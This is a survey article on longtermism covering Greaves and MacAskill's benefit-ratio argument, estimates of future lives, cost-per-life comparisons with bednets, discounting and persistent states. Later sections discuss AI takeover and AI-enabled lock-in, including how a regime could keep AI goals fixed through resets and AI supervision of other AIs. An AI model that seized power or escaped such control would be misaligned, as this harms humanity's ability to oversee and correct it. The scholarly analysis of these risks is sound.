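# Longtermism and the prioritisation of transformative technologies such as advanced AI

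## What longtermism claims and the terms it uses

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes the idea that what people should do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. By comparison, governments and charities that take a long view usually plan for decades, or at most a century. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017, and it spread through effective altruism, a movement and research field that looks for the best ways to help others. Many longtermists believe that a few technologies, above all advanced artificial intelligence, could determine how the rest of history goes, and they rank work on those technologies above most other causes.

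*What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill's book for general readers, bases the case for longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill supports the first with an example borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If a hiker leaves broken glass on a trail and a child later cuts herself on it, the harm is just as bad whether it happens next week or a century from now. The second needs little defence, since far more people could live after us than are alive today if humanity avoids an early end. The third, a claim about cause and effect, is much harder to establish.

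Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that helping future people is a priority. Plant (2023), reviewing the book in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, pointed out that the same premises hold for philosophers: they matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Nobody concludes that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. Plant is right about the logic, because calling something a priority means comparing it with other uses of the same money and effort, and the three premises contain no comparison.

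### Longtermism and strong longtermism

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism as the claim that far-future impact is "the most important feature of our actions today". They split it into an axiological thesis, about how good our options are, and a deontic thesis, about what we ought to do.

The axiological thesis has two clauses, and both apply only to the most important decisions people face today. The first is that "every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future." The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts a surprisingly long time from now, say 100 years. "Near-best" means close to the largest benefit the decision could bring, given the information available at the time. The decisions Greaves and MacAskill have in mind are how a society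 spends money that could go to any cause, how an individual spends such money, and which career a person chooses. They claim that the available far-future benefits are many times larger than the near-term ones, which may themselves be large.

Both clauses rest on a condition that Greaves and MacAskill call the benefit ratio. Let N\* be the largest near-future benefit available, and F′ the largest far-future benefit available from options that do no net harm in the near future. The condition is that F′ is many times N\*. Suppose N\* is 1 and F′ is 100. The best option overall is then worth at least 100, so an option within 10% of the best is worth at least 90. At most 1 of those 90 units can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future, which establishes the second clause. The first clause also requires setting aside options that do net near-term harm. Among the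 remaining options, the largest far-future benefit is 100, and 89 is close to it. The derivation is valid, so the dispute is over whether F′ is that large.

The deontic thesis needs a further premise. Someone can agree that an option would have the best results and still deny that anyone must choose it, because it would break a promise, violate a right or demand too much sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill reply that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the choice violates no serious moral constraint. They think today's most important decisions meet these conditions.

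In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill was very confident that the long-term future should be one priority among others, but less happy to defend in public the claim that it matters most. Members of the public also treat the two claims differently. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 63% of one US sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when they asked a second US sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

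Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case for longtermism covers few risks and few choices. Many longtermists are drawn to a broader view, on which far-future effects determine the value of our options in nearly every choice. Evidence for the narrow view does not automatically support the broader one.

### Expected value

Nobody knows what an action will have done in a million years, so longtermists usually compare actions by their expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Coleman and colleagues give a simple case. One action saves 1 life for certain, and its expected value is 1 life. Another has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of saving none:

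0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives

By this standard the second action is a hundred times better, although it will probably achieve nothing. Many people do not set priorities this way, even after instruction. Coleman and colleagues gave participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, but it did not change how much priority participants gave to preventing extinction.

The probabilities here are degrees of belief. Bostrom (2002) illustrates this in *Existential Risks* with the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because the people making the decision had to act on what they knew.

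### Extinction and the value of future lives

A thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates how much the future could matter. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. Survivors of the first war might rebuild, and most of human history could still lie ahead of them, whereas the second war would end human history.

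Parfit thought two quite different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because of the happiness lost. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would agree because there could be no further science, art or progress towards a just world.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the British public a version of Parfit's question in which the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of people rather than 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% judged the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying to be the larger one, much as Parfit had predicted. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people that the survivors would have a long and extraordinarily good future. So part of the disagreement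 with Parfit comes from what people are thinking about when they answer. The 77% figure is weaker support for his view than it looks, though, because the researchers stipulated how good the future would be.

A dispute about the value of creating people underlies the comparison. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives adds value. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If a couple could have a happy child and decide not to, the total view implies that, other things equal, the world contains less good than it might have. On the person-affecting view, nobody has lost anything, since the child never exists. In *Summary*, a short guide to Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley describes the person-affecting approach as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives".

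The choice between them changes the verdict on Parfit's wars. If people lose nothing by never being born, the second war is terrible mainly because of the people it kills, and it kills only slightly more people than the first. Greaves and MacAskill assume the total view for their main calculation and argue that their conclusion also holds under several alternatives. Plant objects to any suggestion that the matter is settled, because many philosophers have concluded after serious reflection that we have no reason to create people merely because they would be happy.

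Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Having a car stolen, for example, is a personal and endurable loss, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the event itself, rather than the risk of it. The loss must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted for a decade as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. A world in which people live on but can never develop any further would count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died to bring it about.

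Longtermists use a separate term, trajectory change, for a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

### Transformative technology

A transformative technology is one that could change the course of civilisation about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The wording comes from the debate about AI, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, those two revolutions. He introduced the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which was about to make risks from advanced AI a major focus.

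Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a second definition, which an AI system can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of total wages, at about the cost of employing people.
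- It could itself be the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The term is broader than "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An AI system that sped up science enormously but did little else would be neither, yet it could still be transformative. Karnofsky wanted the broader term partly because narrower systems like this might carry different risks and benefits.

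Readers often take "transformative" to mean something smaller than Karnofsky intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history. The shift that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than those associated with the Black Death and both world wars. However, a chart of the past does not show how to recognise such a change early on. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) likewise argues that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would involve. Open Philanthropy was still using the term in 2025, when its *AI Program Update* renamed its programme on risks from advanced AI "Navigating Transformative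 AI".

### How the idea developed

Parfit's comparison of the two wars takes up barely a page at the end of a book on rationality, personal identity and ethics. Nick Bostrom turned the concern into a field of study, beginning with a 2002 classification of existential risks that listed badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of extinction. A year later, as Greaves and MacAskill summarise it, he argued that total utilitarians should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2013 Nick Beckstead started from somewhat broader assumptions and reached the related conclusion that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory.

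Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the idea of existential risk to a wider public and estimated the probability of each of the main dangers. In a 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill tried to show that strong longtermism does not depend on utilitarianism. MacAskill's 2022 book made the more modest case that longtermism is one key priority, and it reached far more readers. Critics have since become part of the academic discussion. A 2025 Oxford University Press volume edited by Greaves and colleagues includes both supporters and opponents, from economics, psychology, law, political science and philosophy. One of its editors, David Thorstad, has argued that in most decisions long-term benefits do not outweigh all the short-term effects.

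### The steps of the argument

Greaves and MacAskill name the points where they think their own case is weakest: the numbers for how much good a given sum can do for the far future, the worry that we are clueless about long-run effects, and the worry that expected value gives too much weight to tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Critics have found other places to press. The full route from the moral premises to work on AI has seven steps:

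1. Future people matter morally. Those who hold person-affecting views doubt that this gives us a reason to bring people into existence.
2. The future could contain an enormous number of lives. If the risk of extinction stays high century after century, the expected number is much smaller.
3. Something we do now can make a lasting difference, usually by changing the odds of a persistent state, a condition such as extinction that will probably last extremely long once it begins. Sceptics reply that most effects fade, or that the same thing would have happened anyway.
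4. In expectation, the far-future benefits are many times larger than the best near-term ones. Cluelessness and tiny probabilities are the main objections here.
5. Transformative technologies offer some of the best opportunities to make that difference. It is unclear whether to hurry them, slow them down or change the order in which they arrive.
6. Advanced AI comes first among them, a ranking that depends on contested estimates of its dangers and of how much anyone can do about them.
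7. We ought to act on this ranking, even at some cost to people alive today. Opponents appeal to what we owe those people, and ask who has the authority to decide on everyone's behalf.

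## How the size of the future enters the calculation

Greaves and MacAskill put numbers on both sides of the benefit ratio, near-term and far-future, in their 2021 working paper, a later version of which appeared in the 2025 Oxford volume. Their far-future calculations all have the same form:

expected lives saved = expected number of future lives × probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the money removes

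"Lives saved" includes lives that would otherwise never begin, so the formula relies on the total view. It also treats a catastrophe as the loss of every future life, which fits extinction and anything equally bad. If the number of future lives is large enough, the result will be large even if the other two factors are tiny.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* contains an earlier example of this multiplication. Ten billion people, replaced once a century for a billion years, come to 100 million billion (10¹⁷) lives, ten million times the number who would die if the Earth ended today. Counting such lives was already controversial when the paper was written.

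### The near-term benchmark

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria, as their benchmark for near-future benefits. Handing out bednets saves a life for about $4,000 on average, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. For strong longtermism to hold, some way of spending $100 to benefit the far future has to do many times better.

They treat 0.025 lives saved as a rough upper limit on what $100 can do in the near term, though they admit that a more speculative project might do better. They leave out work for farmed animals, which might also do better, to avoid comparing species. They also simplify in the near term's favour by assuming that bednets would keep saving lives at this price however much a society spent on them.

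### How many lives the future could hold

Greaves and MacAskill use scenarios that Newberry worked out in *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). Each scenario multiplies the length of civilisation's future by the number of people who live per century.

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
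| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The Earth-only figure starts from how long humanity could expect to survive if it faced only natural dangers. The age of our species suggests at least another 87,000 years, and comparison with other mammals suggests more, so Newberry uses a million years. The United Nations expects world population to reach about 11 billion by 2100. If it stayed there for a million years, over 100 trillion people would live, about a thousand times as many as have lived so far.

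For the Solar System, Newberry assumes that energy sets the limit. The Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so it could support about two billion times as many people, or 20 quintillion per century. Newberry puts the duration somewhere between one million and five billion years, with an average of 2.5 billion. Multiplying the two gives 5 × 10²⁶ lives, which rounds to 10²⁷. (Greaves and MacAskill also round the two inputs, which is why theirs look slightly different.)

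Digital minds would be conscious minds running on computers. They could live in places where people cannot, travel between stars more easily and get more conscious life out of the same energy. Greaves and MacAskill think the leading theories of mind allow for them, but philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious.

There are reasons to expect far fewer people. Birth rates fall as countries grow richer, so the population might shrink indefinitely after 2100. Humanity might also destroy itself, and Newberry reports that most estimates of the risk of extinction in the next hundred years lie between 1% and 20%. But even a 50% chance of having no future would only halve the expected number of lives. By contrast, if the starting estimate is 10 billion lives per century for a million years, a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years would make the expected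 number a hundred times larger.

David Thorstad has argued that this reply works only if the danger eventually passes. The point is still in dispute, because Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, finds Richard Chappell's response to Thorstad persuasive.

### Why the largest scenario dominates the average

The scenarios differ so much in size that the biggest one anyone takes seriously mostly determines the expected number of future lives. Suppose someone is 99% sure that humanity will stay on Earth without digital minds, gives the Solar System scenario just under 1%, and gives the Milky Way scenario 0.01%. Earth then contributes about 10¹⁴ lives to the expected number, the Solar System about 10²⁵, and the Milky Way 10³². Nearly all of the total comes from a scenario this person thinks almost certainly won't happen. Being only 50% sure about Earth would not visibly change the total.

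Newberry's overall estimate is 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom has given larger numbers, 10³⁵ for biological people and 10⁵⁸ if digital people are included, but those are estimates of how many people could live within known physical limits, not how many we should expect.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* takes this reasoning further. If there is one chance in 10¹⁶ that 10⁵⁶ people will live, the expected number is already 10⁴⁰, so on this view there is little point in debating the size of the future. However, nobody has evidence that could distinguish one chance in 10¹⁶ from one in 10³⁰, and the choice between them changes the expected number by a factor of 100 trillion.

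Greaves and MacAskill don't want their case to rest entirely on small chances of speculative futures. They therefore run each calculation on three estimates of the expected number of lives:

- **Main estimate, 10²⁴.** They believe any reasonable estimate is at least this high. One chance in a thousand of the Solar System scenario would be enough to reach it.
- **Low estimate, 10¹⁸.** This corresponds to one chance in a billion of the Solar System scenario, with no chance of digital minds or of settling other stars.
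- **Restricted estimate, 10¹⁴.** This is the Earth-only scenario, with no chance of anything larger.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reach 10¹⁴ expected lives in a different way. They assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion lives per century. Calculated this way, even the lowest estimate depends on a future with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

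### The AI case

Greaves and MacAskill's best example is work to make artificial superintelligence safer. They have two kinds of disaster in mind: AI systems that take power from humanity, and a dictator who uses AI to make a regime permanent. Either could be a persistent state. The calculation covers catastrophes at least as bad as extinction, and it goes as follows:

1. The probability of such a catastrophe over the coming century is 0.1%, or 10⁻³.
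2. Spending $1 billion carefully would avert 1% of these catastrophes, or 10⁻².
3. So $1 billion reduces the risk by 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, which is 0.001 percentage points.
4. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by 10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁻¹².

The benefit of spending $100 is 10⁻¹² multiplied by the number of future lives. That comes to a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted estimate. Even 100 lives is 4,000 times as many as the same money saves through bednets.

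The two percentages have very different support. The 0.1% is deliberately low. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%, and they say expert judgement tends to fall between 1% and 10%. The 1% is their own estimate. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much good AI safety spending does, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured it.

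Step 4 also assumes that $100 does a ten-millionth of what $1 billion does. Greaves and MacAskill defend this by arguing that organisations working on these risks accept small donations and that the first money spent on a problem usually does the most good. But if later money does less good, the figures go out of date as a field grows. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focusing on risks from superintelligence, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Greaves and MacAskill weren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

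### Asteroids and pandemics

The asteroid case has better data and a much smaller risk. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and covered more than 99% of the sky for asteroids at least 10 km wide, the size that might cause extinction. Before the survey, the chance of such an impact in a given century was about 1 in 1.5 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth, through deflection or through shelters and stored food. On these figures, each $100 reduced the risk of extinction by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is worth 500 million lives on the main estimate, but only 0.05 on the restricted one, twice the bednet figure.

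Even this narrow advantage depends on which costs are included. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) puts the total spent on detection at around $600 million. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that comes to about $18,000 per life saved, more than four times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The lower cost is probably the fairer one to use here, because the search for the largest asteroids was nearly complete by 2012, so later spending can't have reduced the risk of extinction by much.

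Continuing the search would achieve less. The chance that an undetected asteroid of this size will hit Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the rest might cost $1.2 billion. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 would save 0.00003 lives on the restricted estimate, roughly a thousandth of what bednets achieve. Newberry's figure for the same work is far more favourable, at under $1,800 per life, but it leaves out the 1% chance that an impact causes extinction and the 5% chance that a warning helps. Including both makes the estimated effectiveness 2,000 times lower.

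For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill start from published estimates of the chance of an extinction-level outbreak over the next century, which range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They drop the method behind the highest estimates because it has known flaws, and average the others to get about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would cut this risk by 1%. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent this way saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than $100 spent on bednets. The published estimates vary too widely for such a small difference to show much. The $250 billion is also at the top of the range of likely costs, and would pay for general improvements in healthcare rather than measures aimed at preventing extinction.

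The table shows the expected number of lives saved per $100, which for bednets is 0.025.

| Use of the money | Main (10²⁴) | Low (10¹⁸) | Restricted (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Stronger healthcare systems | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

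On the main and low estimates, every project beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, only AI beats them by a wide margin, so the case for strong longtermism then rests almost entirely on the AI figures.

### Which inputs would reverse the result

Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which the AI case also fails. They suppose that there are 10¹⁴ future lives, that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that spending $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Each $1 billion then lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁰, so each $100 lowers it by 10⁻¹⁷ and saves 0.001 lives. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree.

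Reaching that result takes pessimism about more than one input. If the probability of catastrophe stays at 0.1% and only the share averted drops to 0.001%, $100 still saves 0.1 lives, four times the bednet figure. If only that share changed, AI safety would match bednets when $1 billion averted one catastrophe in 400,000. But errors in different inputs can multiply, so if the probability, the share averted and the number of future lives are each about 16 times too high, the 4,000-fold advantage disappears.

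The case for AI safety depends less on the size of the future than one might expect. If both percentages are right, AI safety saves as many lives per dollar as bednets once there are 25 billion future lives, or two and a half centuries at ten billion per century. If we counted only the roughly eight billion people alive now, all of whom would die in the catastrophe, each $100 would still save 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets save. A sceptic would therefore do better to question the 1% than estimates of how many people might live in the Milky Way. The size of the future matters much more for asteroid detection, because finding the remaining large asteroids matches bednets only if we expect about 10¹⁷ future lives.

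Greaves and MacAskill also have a fallback in case no current project does more good than bednets. A society could pay for research into better projects, or invest its money until a good opportunity came along. To defeat the argument, a critic would then have to show that no such opportunity will ever turn up. *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, a post about their 2019 draft, counts this among the most important parts of the case. A commenter on the post replied that we may never be able to identify such a project in advance, and that the savings or the knowledge could end up in the wrong hands.

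### Discounting the future

All these sums give a life in the distant future the same weight as a life today. Someone with a positive rate of pure time preference would give it less weight simply because it comes later. Economists also discount for other reasons, for example because an extra dollar does less for people who are richer than we are. The expected number of lives already accounts for the chance that future people will never exist.

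Even a low discount rate has huge effects over long periods. At 1% a year, a life's value shrinks by a factor of 1.01 for each year it lies in the future. Over 1,000 years the factor reaches about 21,000, so preventing one death today would be worth as much as preventing 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now. Over 10,000 years the factor exceeds 10⁴³, so a century in the most populous scenario, with 10³⁴ people, would count for less than a billionth of one life today.

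The same 1% discount rate is enough to defeat the AI case on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives. If those lives are spread evenly over a million years, there are 100 million a year. After discounting, they are equivalent to 10 billion present lives, of which only about 3.7 billion come after the first hundred years. The far-future benefit of spending $100 therefore falls from 100 lives to 0.0037, about a seventh of what the same sum achieves through bednets.

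In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill use a similar example with an endless future. They put the value of everything after year 100 at about a third of the value of the first hundred years. The correct figure is nearly 60%, but they are right that a 1% rate would give the far future less weight than the near future.

Much lower rates weaken the argument less. At 0.1% a year, the restricted estimate is still about 0.09 lives per $100 spent on AI safety, three or four times the bednet figure. *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”* says that the argument can still hold if the rate is low enough. It also suggests that the argument could hold at a 1% rate if total wellbeing grew by more than 1% a year for, say, 10,000 years. Such growth is hard to believe, because wellbeing would have to increase more than 10⁴³-fold, while even the most populous scenario has only about 10²⁴ times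 as many people per century as now.

The main argument against pure time preference is that when a person lives is morally irrelevant. Wilkinson lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit among those who defend this kind of impartiality. A pure time preference of 1% a year also implies that someone living a thousand years ago would have been right to save one neighbour rather than 21,000 of us, which few people would accept.

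Those who favour a positive rate often object that a zero rate, which counts every later generation fully, might require people today to save most of their income for descendants who will probably be richer. Other supporters of a positive rate say that public policy should reflect how impatient people really are. Greaves and MacAskill describe a zero rate as almost universally accepted among moral philosophers, but economists are more divided. In one survey of academic experts on discounting, 38% favoured a rate between zero and 0.1%, and the median among the rest was 1%.

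A few philosophers think we may care more about our contemporaries, much as we care more about our friends. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would justify enough discounting to undermine longtermism. A fixed preference weakens their argument less than an annual discount rate would, because the penalty does not grow each year. If people alive today counted ten times as much as anyone in the far future, AI safety would still be worth 10 lives per $100 on the restricted estimate, or 400 times as much as bednets.

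## How a present action could affect the distant future

Most actions have no foreseeable effect on the world a thousand years later. A new school helps its pupils and perhaps their children, but after a few centuries nobody could say whether it had left the town better off. Greaves and MacAskill use the term "washing-out hypothesis" for the general claim that the expected difference between two actions shrinks so quickly over time that near-term effects usually determine which is better. If that were true of every option a society has, strong longtermism would be false, no matter how many people the future held.

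Suppose the school's foreseeable yearly benefit halves every 20 years. After a century, about 3% of it remains. Even if humanity lasted forever, the total would equal only about 29 years of the original benefit, and nearly all of it would come within the first hundred years.

The hypothesis concerns expected effects, which may differ from actual ones. Delaying someone on the way home may change which child they later conceive, and so who is alive in the year 3000. Greaves and MacAskill accept that actual effects need not die out, and that foreseeable effects wash out in some decisions. Their argument requires only one option whose foreseeable effects last.

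### Changes to humanity's trajectory

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord pictures the future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time, and the height of the curve is the value humanity achieves at each moment. For a classical utilitarian, that value would be all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals the curve's duration multiplied by its average height. The value of an action is the area between the original curve and the altered one. The school adds a small bump, after which the two curves rejoin.

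Preventing an existential catastrophe keeps the value of future years from collapsing early. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, each worth 1 unit of value. Lowering the risk of immediate extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth 1,000 units. Improving humanity's moral values just before they become permanent is also worth 1,000 units if it makes every later year 0.1% better. Both gains double if the future is twice as long.

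If we speed up progress so that we reach every later stage a year sooner, the whole curve moves one year to the left. If the end date stays the same, this achieves nothing on a flat curve. But if the curve climbs from 1 unit a year now to 10 at the end, we skip a year at 1 and gain a year at 10, for a net gain of 9 units, whether the climb takes a thousand years or a billion. If the end also comes a year sooner, we lose a year at 1 without gaining one at 10. Ord also considers a permanent acceleration, which would compress the curve so that our lead over the original path kept growing.

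The picture works only if we can add up value across time. It also leaves out any part of morality that does not concern value, such as rules we must never break.

### Persistent states

To find actions whose effects would not wash out over time, Greaves and MacAskill imagine a space of every possible state of the world at a given moment. History is a path through that space, and persistent states are regions that the path is unlikely to leave for a very long time after entering. An action's effects can last if two or more such regions differ greatly in value, the world has not yet entered any of them but soon might, and the action changes the odds of entering a better one.

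For example, suppose two states would each last a million years, and one is better by 1 unit a year. An action that raises the chance of the better state from 50% to 50.1% is worth 0.001 × 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units, even if the action takes only a day.

For an action to affect the distant future, the alternative to what it brings about must also be something that would have lasted, as Tarsney stresses in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). If campaigners ban a cruel practice that would have died out 20 years later anyway, they have prevented only 20 years of it, however long the ban lasts. Persistence also has no value by itself. A corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years, but it won't do anyone any good.

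### Extinction

Extinction fits this structure best. Humans would almost certainly not evolve again, while a humanity that avoids extinction could last a very long time. The danger may also be soon. Ord points out that work on existential risk can target an event in the near future and still have value proportional to everything humanity might later achieve.

But something else might take our place if we went extinct. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survive. If no species did, he thinks there is still a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both figures are exactly 50%, the chance that our region stays empty is only 25%. Preventing extinction would then be worth a quarter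 as much as if nothing replaced us, assuming the replacements were as good as we are. This fourfold reduction is small compared with the 4,000-fold advantage that Greaves and MacAskill calculate for AI safety. But if the replacements were much better than us, preventing extinction could do more harm than good.

An AI takeover would probably not leave the universe empty, because the AI systems would build a civilisation of their own. To call this a long-term loss, we have to judge that their civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill argues that anyone willing to make that judgement should also be willing to compare different futures under human control. If he is right, we can predict the long-term value of events other than extinction.

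### Lock-in through AI

Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. Greaves and MacAskill describe a scenario in which an authoritarian state develops superintelligence first and uses it to take over the world. AI police prevent rebellions and an AI army rules out a coup. Before dying, the leader hands control to an AI system with the same goals, or to a digital copy of his mind. This successor does not age, can copy itself as easily as we copy software, and can monitor every part of society.

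Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible for a regime to last into the distant future. They begin with the reasons past regimes fell, including invasion, the death of leaders, rebellion, and new technologies that favoured new values. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and loyal AI soldiers would not mutiny.

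The regime would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions leave gaps for later generations to fill, but an institution with AGI could store an entire mind that understood its founders' aims and consult it about new cases. Digital copies can be extremely reliable. If each copy of a binary digit has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority of nine copies will be wrong about one time in 80 million. Keeping the copies far apart protects them against local disasters that could damage many at once.

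Storing an AI system perfectly does not guarantee that its values stay constant, because it has to keep learning about the world and its goals might shift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version whenever an important decision comes up. The institution could brief several copies differently and compare their answers. It could also have trusted systems supervise the systems that had learned more, and reset the supervised systems often.

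Finally, the regime would have to defend itself. With overwhelming economic and military power, it might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle space. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

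The decisive moment could come well before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. He bases this estimate on personal judgement, not a model.

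### Reasons to doubt that anything would stay locked in

Many attempts to make things permanent have failed. MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette ball, whose path is unpredictable until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, but not that history can reach a stable state. Removing one cause of change may also do little to make things last, because other causes remain. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

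Their technical case is also incomplete, because they know of no convincing objection to total stability but cannot rule out every way in which an AI system's values might drift. An institution could forbid the inquiries most likely to change its mind, or halt technological progress. But if it halted progress too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. They also assume that someone will learn to give AI systems the intended goals. If no one did, ordinary politics would probably still not return, because they expect that AI systems with the wrong goals would end up in charge.

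Societies that think hard about ethics may also eventually reach similar conclusions wherever they start. Early choices would then matter much less, except in societies that refused to think about ethics. It is also unclear whether anyone would build such a regime. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that it is feasible, and they acknowledge that almost nobody might want an institution they could never change. MacAskill thinks people would try, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves and holding power helps with almost any goal.

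Even if lock-in is likely, longtermists may not be able to steer it. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, agree that values could lock in, but doubt that longtermist values would do so while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. They add that harming is easier than helping, so even well-meant actions tend to have harmful side effects. Both points give reason to doubt that our efforts will favour the better of the possible persistent states.

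### Tarsney's model

Tarsney quantifies the chance that a lasting effect will eventually stop mattering. As an example, he compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year of healthy life. The other is research that makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. He counts only the benefits that come after those thousand years.

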